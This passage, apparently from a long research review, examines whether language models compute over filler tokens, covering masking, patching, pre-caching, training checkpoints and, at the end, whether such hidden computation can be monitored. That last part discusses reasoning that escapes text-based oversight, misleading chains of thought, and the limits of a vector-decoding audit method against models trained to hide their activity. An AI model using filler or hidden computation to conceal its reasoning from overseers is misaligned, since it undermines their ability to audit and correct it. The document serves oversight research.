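In the strictest version, the filler positions couldn't attend to any earlier text, so their vectors contained no information about the two numbers and couldn't hold any part of the calculation. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler. The table shows accuracy with and without the masks.

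| Prompt and filler | Filler blocked from | No filler | Filler, no mask | Filler, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting | All earlier text | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| No examples, counting (second set of tests) | All earlier text | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| No examples, counting (second set of tests) | The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| No examples, counting (second set of tests) | Other filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
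| Ten examples, random numbers | All earlier text | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | The question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

Blocking the filler from the question never removed the gain. In the first row, the filler also raised the average log probability of the correct answer, by 0.63 without the mask and 0.64 with it. This measure can detect changes too small to affect accuracy, and it also showed no loss from the mask.

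Baherwani and colleagues emphasize the result without solved examples, where filler might help by improving the format of the answer. The gain also remained after masking when the prompt contained ten examples, which makes format a less complete explanation. That gain is less certain, though, because it was only 2 to 4 points. The gain could also come from a shift in positions or a different distribution of attention, and the masking tests don't distinguish between these causes.

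The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. In the second set of tests, three rows report the same condition, unmasked counting without examples, but their scores range from 47.2 to 50.8 percent. Masks that changed accuracy by 1 or 2 points may therefore have had no effect. Blocking attention between filler tokens lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which is also less than the 3.6-point spread between those rows, so it is weak evidence for Baherwani and colleagues' suggestion that the tokens build on one another.

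The masking result doesn't contradict the transplants, which involved a different model and different tasks. It also doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 gains about 10 points on the same kind of multiplication. Pauses before the question gave Opus 4.5 no clear benefit, which is some evidence that filler helps the model only when the filler can attend to the question. Researchers can't check this by applying masks to Opus 4.5, because its weights aren't public.

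### Which layers determine the effect of filler

Baherwani and colleagues also studied Qwen3-235B on counting the variables in a piece of code. Every kind of filler helped, but animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers, so the researchers tried to find out where the difference arose.

They used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. At one layer at a time, they took the vectors at all the filler positions from a run with animal names and put them into a run with Fibonacci numbers. They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

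recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy)

| Layer patched | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching in the first 30 or so layers recovered more than 90 percent of the difference, while patching at layer 70 or later recovered none of it. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but caution that the vectors there may steer later computation without containing any of the useful calculation.

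The result at layer 0 supports this caution. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the average of the filler vectors. At layer 0 the probes scored 20 percent, the same as guessing, so there was no sign of the answer in these vectors. Replacing them still recovered 95 percent of the difference. The patch had in effect changed the filler from Fibonacci numbers to animal names, and the remaining layers processed it accordingly.

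The decline in recovery after layer 30 may be more informative. By then, the answer position has already drawn some information from the Fibonacci filler, and a later patch can't undo that. This suggests that much of the filler's influence reaches the answer between about layers 30 and 70.

In later layers, the probes did find information about the answer. At layer 75, they were 70.0 percent accurate with animal names, 54.7 percent with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0 percent without filler. The animal names therefore seem to help the model build up more information about the question. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and Baherwani and colleagues report no transplants between different questions for this task.

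The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens gave most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Patching a single position had no meaningful effect, so the benefit depends on many positions, especially the early ones.

The masking tests used multiplication, while the patching and probes used variable counting. So it is unclear whether animal names would still help with variable counting if they couldn't attend to the code.

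### Meaningless tokens that shift activations

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, offer a different explanation, in which the model doesn't use the extra tokens to compute anything about the question. They inserted long rows of meaningless tokens, such as slashes, between the system prompt and a math problem. Because the slashes came before the problem, the model couldn't use them to work on it. Six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters still improved by 0.2 to 5.2 points on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

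The explanation starts from the fact that attention weights must add up to 1. If the slashes take 5 percent of the attention at some position, only 95 percent remains for the other tokens. In the first layer, the effect is roughly:

new attention output = 0.95 × old attention output + a small shift from the slashes

According to Shi and colleagues, this change passes into the feedforward part of the layer and spreads out its activations, the numbers it computes internally, so that fewer are close to zero and more are large. They found that digits, operators and conjunctions have an especially high share of activations near zero. They suggest that the shift strengthens the model's representation of these tokens, which matter for reasoning.

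To test the idea, they removed the slashes and changed the activations directly, pushing near-zero values in the first layer away from zero by random amounts.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | With meaningless tokens | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
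| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Changing the activations raised accuracy about as much as adding the slashes did, as the explanation predicts. But the two changes could raise accuracy for different reasons, so the similar gains don't prove that the slashes work through the activations.

The gains are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points. On MATH-500, meaningless tokens raised Llama's score by 1.9 points in this comparison but by only 0.3 points in an average of five runs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends heavily on the number of tokens and their placement, and choosing a suitable number for each test can exaggerate the gain. Their mathematical argument also has a gap, because it treats the shift as random noise that averages to zero, although they first describe it as a push in roughly one direction.

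Even if the explanation is right for these models, it doesn't easily extend to filler placed after the question. Question tokens can't attend to later filler, so the filler can't change their activations, though it could still affect the answer tokens. The explanation also predicts that filler before the question can help, but such filler didn't help Opus 4.5 or improve results on Brauer and colleagues' tasks. The explanation fits the masking results for Qwen3-235B better, since filler that can't attend to the question can still change how the answer position distributes its attention.

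### Where extra computation is established

The evidence for extra computation is strongest for DeepSeek V3 on three tasks: adding a number to one fact, adding two facts, and solving small systems of equations. On all three, the transplants show that the answer depends on question-specific information in the dots. In small models trained on 3SUM, the frozen-layer test by Pfau and colleagues also indicates that information about the answer builds up along the dots.

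The logit lens shows a similar pattern for Kimi K2 on two-fact questions, but Brauer and colleagues report transplants only for DeepSeek V3. On questions about the letters in a name, they found the relevant city or element in both models' vectors but did not test whether the answer depended on it. Extra computation is likely in these cases but not established.

Extra computation is also the most likely explanation for Opus 4.5's gains on multiplication and generated arithmetic, where filler helped only when it came after the question. On competition problems, Greenblatt's controls rule out the prompt's wording as the cause, but not other general effects of the tokens. For Qwen3-235B, the masking results are evidence against extra computation on multiplication, and the cause of its gain on variable counting is still unknown.

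Even for DeepSeek V3, nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from computation at the dots. Researchers could test this by replacing the stored contents of the dots with their average over many questions, which would remove information about the particular question but keep any general effect of the filler. On systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. If averaging the contents brought accuracy back to 31 percent, the whole gain would depend on the question-specific information. If accuracy fell only partway, the gain that remained would come from a general effect of the filler.

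## How could language models acquire the ability without dense supervision?

On 3SUM, small models failed to use filler dots unless their training also included parallelizable chains of thought, yet many large models do better with filler tokens despite no known training for it. Most likely, large models reuse circuits they already have for answering in a single pass, and ordinary training has taught them to store results at one position for use at a later one. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and no study has tracked how the ability develops during the training of a model that clearly has it.

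### The two conditions for emergence

Pfau and colleagues (2024) expected language models to start using filler under two conditions. Natural text would have to contain many problems that a model can solve in parallel, within TC0, and provide parallelizable supervision for those problems.

An invoice can meet both conditions. Suppose it lists 3 chairs at $40, 2 desks at $150 and 4 lamps at $25. The line totals of $120, $300 and $100 each depend on only one line, so a model can compute all three in parallel. They also appear before the grand total of $520, so each one is a training target.

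To use filler, a model would also have to do such calculations when the intermediate results are missing. Models learned to do this for 3SUM by training on a mix of examples with written sums and examples with dots. Ordinary text may contain a looser equivalent of this mix, since the same kind of problem can appear with a worked solution in one document and only a final answer in another.

Pfau and colleagues didn't estimate how often text meets either condition. We can't infer this frequency from the gains in later models, because those models could have acquired the ability in another way.

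### A new algorithm or a more reliable old one

On the longer 3SUM lists, the small models learned a method that depended on the dots. Large models instead gain on tasks they already partly solve.

DeepSeek V3, for example, solves some of the systems of equations without filler, so it can evidently carry out all the steps in a single pass, but it succeeds more often with filler.

DeepSeek V3 also gained from filler on simple sums, which Pfau and colleagues had expected to be too easy for filler to help large models. They based this on a theory about problems beyond what a single pass can express. Adding two numbers is well within that limit, so filler must help with something else, such as recalling a fact early enough to use it.

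Making an existing skill more reliable may take much less training than learning a new algorithm, so the gains in large models don't contradict the failures on 3SUM. None of the studies of recent models tested whether they could use dots, without special training, to solve 3SUM lists they can't solve immediately.

### Does ordinary training teach models to store results for later?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which the vectors at earlier positions can become useful for predicting later tokens. In pre-caching, a position computes something that only later predictions need. With breadcrumbs, a position computes what it needs to predict its own next token, which also happens to help later predictions. A filler dot is usually followed by another dot, which is easy to predict, so computing over filler requires something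 like pre-caching.

The researchers measured pre-caching by comparing ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the loss at one position can't change the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read those vectors, but training doesn't reward it for making them useful to later positions.

The first task was an artificial one in which the model receives a random number *x* and a switch at each position. If the switch is off, the model outputs *x*. If it is on, the model outputs the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the output at that position doesn't need it.

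Two-layer models with ordinary training learned this method even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, so about 90 percent of the stored sines were never useful. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

No training target gave the value of an individual past sine, so the models learned to compute these values from the sums alone. But partial progress helps more on this task than on 3SUM, because each correct sine brings the total closer to its target, whereas a single correct pair sum on 3SUM rarely changes the answer.

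#### How much pre-caching natural text teaches

On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs explained most of that benefit. In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew as models went from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This suggests that much larger models pre-cache more, but it is a long extrapolation to DeepSeek V3, which is about 240 times the size of the largest Pythia model tested. The Pythia models also started from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of the gap could come from the disruption of switching to myopic training.

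Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under ordinary training and 3.29 under myopic training. Their method also prevents later losses from changing how earlier positions compute their attention keys and values, which may partly explain the difference from the GPT-2 result.

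Pre-caching seems to depend on the kind of text. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features, which are directions in a model's vectors, from Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features related to code and other formal text were especially common both among those that mainly affected the next token and among those that mainly affected later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to find paths held a lot of information about tokens well ahead, while models trained on a formal grammar held information mainly about the next few. Training on code and structured problems may therefore teach more pre-caching than training on ordinary prose.

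#### A small model that learned to use padding

Wu and colleagues also tested a form of filler directly. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to five digits, without any written intermediate steps. Each number began with its last digit and ended with zeros as padding, so 73 × 45 became:

3 7 0 0 0 × 5 4 0 0 0 =

In a second dataset, the padding extended each number to ten digits. The extra zeros added no information about the problem but gave the model more positions before the answer. The longer padding improved accuracy with ordinary training and substantially reduced it with myopic training, as we would expect if ordinary training teaches the model to compute at the zeros.

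These models seem to have learned to use filler without targets for intermediate results. The form of the answer may explain why they succeeded where the dots-only 3SUM models failed. A 3SUM answer is a single True or False, while a product has several digits, each with its own loss. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and higher digits depend on progressively more of the input, so the answer provides a series of targets from easy to hard.

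Wu and colleagues compared separately trained models and didn't examine what the vectors at the zeros contained. Their experiment is still the most direct evidence that ordinary next-token training can teach this skill when the answers are informative enough.

### Reusing circuits from single-pass answers

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns for one position can also run at positions that don't need it. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

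They measured its effect in a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next, but the model represents them anyway. The researchers traced this to three parts of the training signal, with these 95 percent confidence intervals for each part's influence:

| Source of the training signal | Influence on squares irrelevant to the next move |
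|---|---|
| The position's own next token | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later tokens that read from this position (pre-caching) | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Training of the same weights through other paths (circuit sharing) | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Circuit sharing had the largest influence. The model represented these squares mostly because the same weights were useful elsewhere.

The same process could give a language model useful results at filler positions. Suppose the model has learned to recall tungsten's atomic number, 74, just before writing it. When dots follow a question about tungsten, the same layers run at every dot. If the vector at a dot resembles the vector at the position where the model usually answers, the model may recall 74 there too. The answer position can then read the number from the dot, even though no dot had 74 as a training target.

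Circuit reuse fits the layout that Brauer and colleagues found in DeepSeek V3, which resembled the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions. It would also explain why filler helps on tasks a model already partly solves, because the model needs a working circuit before it can run that circuit at more positions.

But reuse doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek V3 holds two atomic numbers at different dots. If the same circuits ran at every dot, we might expect both numbers to appear at every dot. A reader of *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* asked whether models use positional information to determine which part of the computation happens at each token, but the question still has no clear answer.

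GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3 480B gained little or nothing, although we would expect nearly every capable model to benefit if reuse were automatic. A model may also need to have learned to retrieve results from earlier positions, which pre-caching teaches. The two explanations complement each other, since circuit sharing would produce the results at the dots and pre-caching would enable the model to retrieve them at later positions.

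### Do few-shot examples teach the skill?

Solved examples with filler contain no intermediate results, so unlike the pair sums for 3SUM, they can't show a model how to compute over the dots. They could still prompt a model to use an ability it already has.

Examples in the prompt aren't enough by themselves for a model to benefit from filler tokens. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had such examples and still showed no gain. Later models did gain from similar prompts, so the difference must come mainly from the models.

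Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler tokens need to attend to the examples in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-235B ten solved multiplication problems and blocked the filler after the new question from attending to them. Accuracy changed by no more than 1 or 2 points. But filler added only a few points in these tests, so a change of that size could be a large share of the gain. The answer position could also still attend to the examples. The result makes it less likely that the model uses the examples to determine what to compute at the filler positions, but doesn't rule it out.

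### Could later training have taught it?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions, and many also use reinforcement learning to improve its written reasoning. Another reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that this practice might carry over to filler. A model that has learned to review its earlier attempts in text and try something different might do a weaker version in its vectors.

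Reinforcement learning on written reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary. According to Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both gained from filler without this training. Kimi K2.5, which had it, gained only slightly more than Kimi K2 on sums of two facts.

This comparison doesn't rule out other kinds of later training. The weights of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are public, but their full training data isn't. Their developers might have included many worked solutions, or even data with filler, without saying so. To find out when the ability appears, researchers need models with public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

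#### Filler across the training of OLMo 2

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the research institute AI2, on the 1,172 science questions of ARC Challenge. The filler was 64 line breaks.

Filler lowered accuracy throughout the first stage of pretraining, which covered about 5 trillion tokens and over 90 percent of the training. Accuracy with filler caught up to the baseline and slightly passed it only in the middle to late part of the second stage. During instruction tuning, filler raised accuracy by about one percentage point at all 14 checkpoints tested.

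If this small gain is real, it began before instruction tuning, which would count against the idea that only later training teaches models to benefit from filler. Jang and colleagues suggest that a model first needs enough exposure to varied data and enough skill with language. But the timing also fits any other change that came with the second stage, such as a different data mix.

But the gain is too small to support a firm conclusion. One point is about 12 of the 1,172 questions. If filler changed whether the answer was correct on 5 percent of the questions, the standard error would be about 0.65 points. The 14 instruction-tuning checkpoints aren't independent confirmations, because they come from one training run and were tested on the same questions.

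The task is also poorly suited to detecting computation over filler. Science questions depend heavily on knowledge, and the prompts contained no solved examples, so line breaks might have changed how the model responded. The early losses may just mean that the model hadn't yet learned to handle long rows of line breaks.

Jang and colleagues' results for finished models raise the same concern. This table shows accuracy on ARC Challenge with 64 spaces as filler.

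| Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.2% | 95.1% |

The smallest model, SmolLM2, gained by far the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that filler makes up for its limited capacity. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's finding that weak models gain nothing from filler, although the tasks and prompts were very different. SmolLM2 may have handled the prompt poorly, and the spaces may have helped with that rather than with reasoning. A test with solved examples, or with the same spaces before the question, would help distinguish these explanations.

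### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

The most useful experiment would repeat the checkpoint test on tasks where filler has a large and well-understood effect, such as sums of facts and systems of equations. Researchers could take an open pretraining run of a model strong enough to solve some of the questions, and measure accuracy at each checkpoint with and without filler. Each prompt should contain solved examples in the same format, and a control should put the filler before the question.

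If circuit reuse is enough, uplift from filler tokens should appear soon after the model starts to solve the questions in a single pass. A long delay would suggest that the model must also learn something else, such as how to read results from filler positions. If uplift appeared only after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, that would suggest the ability came from this later training. Swapping the stored contents of the filler positions between questions at several checkpoints would show when during training the answer starts to depend on them.

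Base models, which have had only pretraining, offer a simpler test. The January 2026 post *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens* describes one design, which repeats each token immediately as filler and measures how well the model predicts the original tokens, ignoring the copies. It also proposes fine-tuning the models to use the additional positions. This design tests models on ordinary text instead of a few artificial tasks. However, most words in ordinary text take little computation to predict, so averaging over all of them could hide a benefit on the few that need more.

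To test pre-caching, researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one of them myopically, and compare how much each gains from filler. Wu and colleagues did this for multiplication, but not with a language model trained on general text. The myopic model would probably be worse at the tasks even without filler, so researchers would need to compare the two on questions of similar difficulty for each.

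Changing the pretraining data would test Pfau and colleagues' second condition. One model could train on text with worked tables and other parallelizable solutions, and another on the same text with the intermediate results removed. If only the first model improved when given filler tokens, natural text would have supplied the supervision that the small models needed. Testing both models on 3SUM would show whether they had learned to search in parallel over the dots or had only become more reliable at problems they could already solve.

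## Can computation over filler tokens be monitored?

An overseer can't tell from the text alone what a model computed over a row of dots, but can often find out by reading the model's internal vectors, at least for simple calculations. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases on four kinds of questions, with the help of a second language model.

### What worries overseers about filler

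Pfau and colleagues point out that the most widely used methods for making language models behave well all judge or compare the tokens a model writes. Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that lead to bad outputs. If a model reasons over filler, these methods have no written reasoning to judge. They therefore warn of "unauditable, hidden computations" that have less and less to do with the visible chain of thought.

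Dots are the extreme case of filler. Any text that is easy to produce, such as placeholder Latin or a restatement of the user's question, can serve as filler if a harder token follows it. Pfau and colleagues describe such text as uninformative at best. At worst it is misleading, because it can describe reasoning that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A lack of reasoning is also harder to notice in a fluent paragraph than in a row of dots.

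### Do long plans still have to be written out?

A common argument is that filler tokens add room for parallel work but no extra layers, so a model still has to write down any long chain of dependent steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this limit measurable by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds: four sums of pairs, then two sums of those results, then one final sum.

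Attention adds up contributions from all the tokens it reads, so by this measure extra tokens do add a little depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the upper bound for a text of *T* tokens is:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

With 512 tokens, the bound is 11,502. Adding 512 filler tokens raises it by less than 0.2 percent, to 11,522. If the model instead writes a meaningful token and reads it back in, it can perform another pass of about 11,500 operations.

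The bound depends on the architecture. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that depth has grown slowly in open models, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on the paper's version of the measure. A model that feeds its vectors back into itself without writing words, as Coconut does, multiplies its depth by the number of such steps. A hundred steps at a depth of 10,000 would allow a hidden chain of a million operations, so the reply would no longer hold for such models.

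Low depth also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are understandable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material humans can understand, even if later training has garbled it. They note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth may have contributed. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

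#### What the measured gains suggest

The gains from filler are consistent with the reply, but they also show how much hidden computation it still allows. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations that take four calculations in a row, so a hidden calculation can be serial if it fits within the model's layers. But accuracy stayed at or near chance on questions that chained four facts, and the gains on competition problems were modest. None of these results comes close to showing a long hidden plan.

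Filler also accounts for only a small part of what some models can do without visible reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly as many competition problems when it answered immediately as it did with filler, so an overseer who banned filler still couldn't see how the model solved most of them.

These gains come from models with no known training to use filler, so they don't show how much a model could gain with such training. Even a short hidden calculation can matter. Filler has also reportedly helped a model meet a simple undisclosed condition in a synthetic test.

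### How to read the hidden values

Brauer and colleagues wanted a method that an auditor could use without knowing the right intermediate values. It requires no training and no labelled examples, and has five steps:

1. Run the model and save its vectors at every layer and every filler position. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, each vector has about 7,000 numbers.
2. Apply the logit lens to each vector, which gives probabilities for about 129,000 possible tokens. The researchers used only layers 30 to 60, where the results are more reliable.
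3. For each token, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position over many questions.
4. Add up the remaining scores over all these layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
5. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

Steps 3 and 4 give each token the following score:

score = sum over layers and positions of (probability for this question − average probability over all questions)

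Suppose that at one dot "Answer" has probability 0.20 for every question, while "93" has probability 0.15 for this question and 0.01 on average. Subtracting the averages gives "Answer" a score of 0 and "93" a score of 0.14. This removes words that come from the prompt's format and keeps those specific to the question.

One of the resulting lists begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". The tokens "5", "Np" and "Californ" appear a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium, whose symbol is Np, is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so "Californ" may be a trace of the answer.

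The judge was either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received the list and the scores but not the original question or the model's answer. It gave its best guess and up to ten alternatives.

### How much the method recovers

The table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two candidates on questions the model answered correctly. Without a judge, the candidates are the highest-scoring tokens of the right kind, such as numbers. On questions about two facts, both atomic numbers had to be in the top two.

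| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

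The score of 35.2 percent is low partly because the test is strict. The method must find two values, and it fails if either of its top two numbers is wrong. When it missed at least one of DeepSeek V3's two atomic numbers, the second was usually the one missing. The second number still appeared somewhere in the list in 77 percent of these cases, typically third among the numbers.

The result for equations covers only one step of each calculation. In the earlier system with *bec* = 50, the model calculates 100, 79, 158 and 129, and the method counts as successful if it finds 79. This middle value is the easiest to find. Across all the systems, the value just before it was in the top two only 11 percent of the time, and the final answer was there 22 percent of the time. Each calculated value was in the top ten at least 64 percent of the time. But the list doesn't show which operations connect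 the numbers, so an auditor would still have to reconstruct the calculation.

When the top number wasn't 79 or its equivalent, it was often still informative. It was the next value in the calculation in 67 percent of these cases and the final answer in another 14 percent. Only 5 percent of these numbers were unrelated to the problem.

The method can also help explain wrong answers. On two-fact questions with ten dots, the sum was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 22 percent of the cases the model answered correctly and 2 percent of those it got wrong. Both atomic numbers were easier to find when the answer was wrong, probably because the sum took up a place in the list of top numbers less often.

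Reinforcement learning on written reasoning doesn't seem to make the hidden values harder to read. Without a judge, both atomic numbers were in the top two in 80.6 percent of cases for Kimi K2.5, which had such training. The researchers tested this on only one task, with the model's written reasoning suppressed.

### What the judge contributes

A judge could score well by guessing what kind of answer the task requires instead of finding the answer in the list. To test for this, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a list from a different question of the same type. With ten dots on two-fact questions, Sonnet's accuracy fell to zero for both models. The judge's success therefore depends on information about the particular question.

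Two further controls tested which part of the list the judge needs:

| List given to Sonnet, two-fact questions | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with both correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| No judge | 35.2% | 74.1% |

Without the words, Sonnet did no better than taking the top two numbers. Names such as "Neptune" evidently helped it choose the right numbers. The judges added almost nothing on the equations, where the variable names are meaningless.

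Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects numbers from the list and does not generate them. The test with random numbers suggests that this is only partly true. Sonnet still named both atomic numbers in 28 to 39 percent of cases, far more often than random replacements could explain, so it must sometimes have derived a number from an element's name. The name comes from the first model's vectors, so this is still a form of decoding, but it works only if the judge has learned how the name and the number are related.

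### Decoding hidden steps in small models

In an earlier attempt, Bharadwaj used a small transformer trained on 3SUM and replaced each dot with the model's next most probable token. This produced a sequence of letters and digits, which Bharadwaj interprets as the model's hidden reasoning.

The replacement tokens gave the same answers as the dots, whereas random tokens gave far fewer matching answers. This shows that the replacement tokens suited the task, but comparing final answers doesn't check whether each recovered step was correct.

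The sequence also may not show what the model computed over the dots. Each replacement token becomes part of the model's input, so the procedure might have switched the model from dots to the written reasoning it had also learned.

Brauer and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the filler in place and reading the vectors without changing them. Their transplants also give independent evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses the information stored at the dots. The small model is a better test case in one respect, because its training data specifies the intermediate steps it should compute. A stronger test would read each dot's vector without replacing any tokens and compare the result with the correct step.

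### Limits of the method

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values have names, such as a number, a city or an element. The logit lens can find a value only if the model stores it in a form that resembles one of its output tokens. It can't detect computation in the attention pattern, or information that the output step ignores. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token. The researchers suggest that a capable judge might infer such a goal or intention from related words, but they haven't tested this.

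The judge's prompts also hinted at what to look for. Even the "neutral" prompt for two-fact questions asked which two numbers the model was thinking about. On questions about capitals, telling the judge to look for a city raised Sonnet's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. An auditor who finds unexplained dots in a model's output might not know whether they encode a number, a name or nothing. Every question in these experiments had a hidden value, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

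Subtracting the average requires many similar questions, which an auditor investigating a single unusual output may not have. The method can work without this step, but less well. On two-fact questions with ten dots, skipping it lowered Sonnet's accuracy for DeepSeek V3 from 82.4 to 73.8 percent. When the filler is counting, subtraction can hurt because it also removes numbers that matter to the answer. Haiku's accuracy within its top ten guesses was 90.6 percent without subtraction and 79.1 percent with it.

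None of the models had an incentive to hide its calculations. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether the method would still work on a model trained to make its internal activity look harmless.

Finally, an auditor needs the model's internal vectors, which for these two models took up about 50 megabytes per question. Anyone with enough hardware can get these vectors from a model with public weights. For Claude, Gemini and GPT models, outside researchers can measure whether filler improves the answers, but they need the developer's cooperation to see what the filler positions contain.
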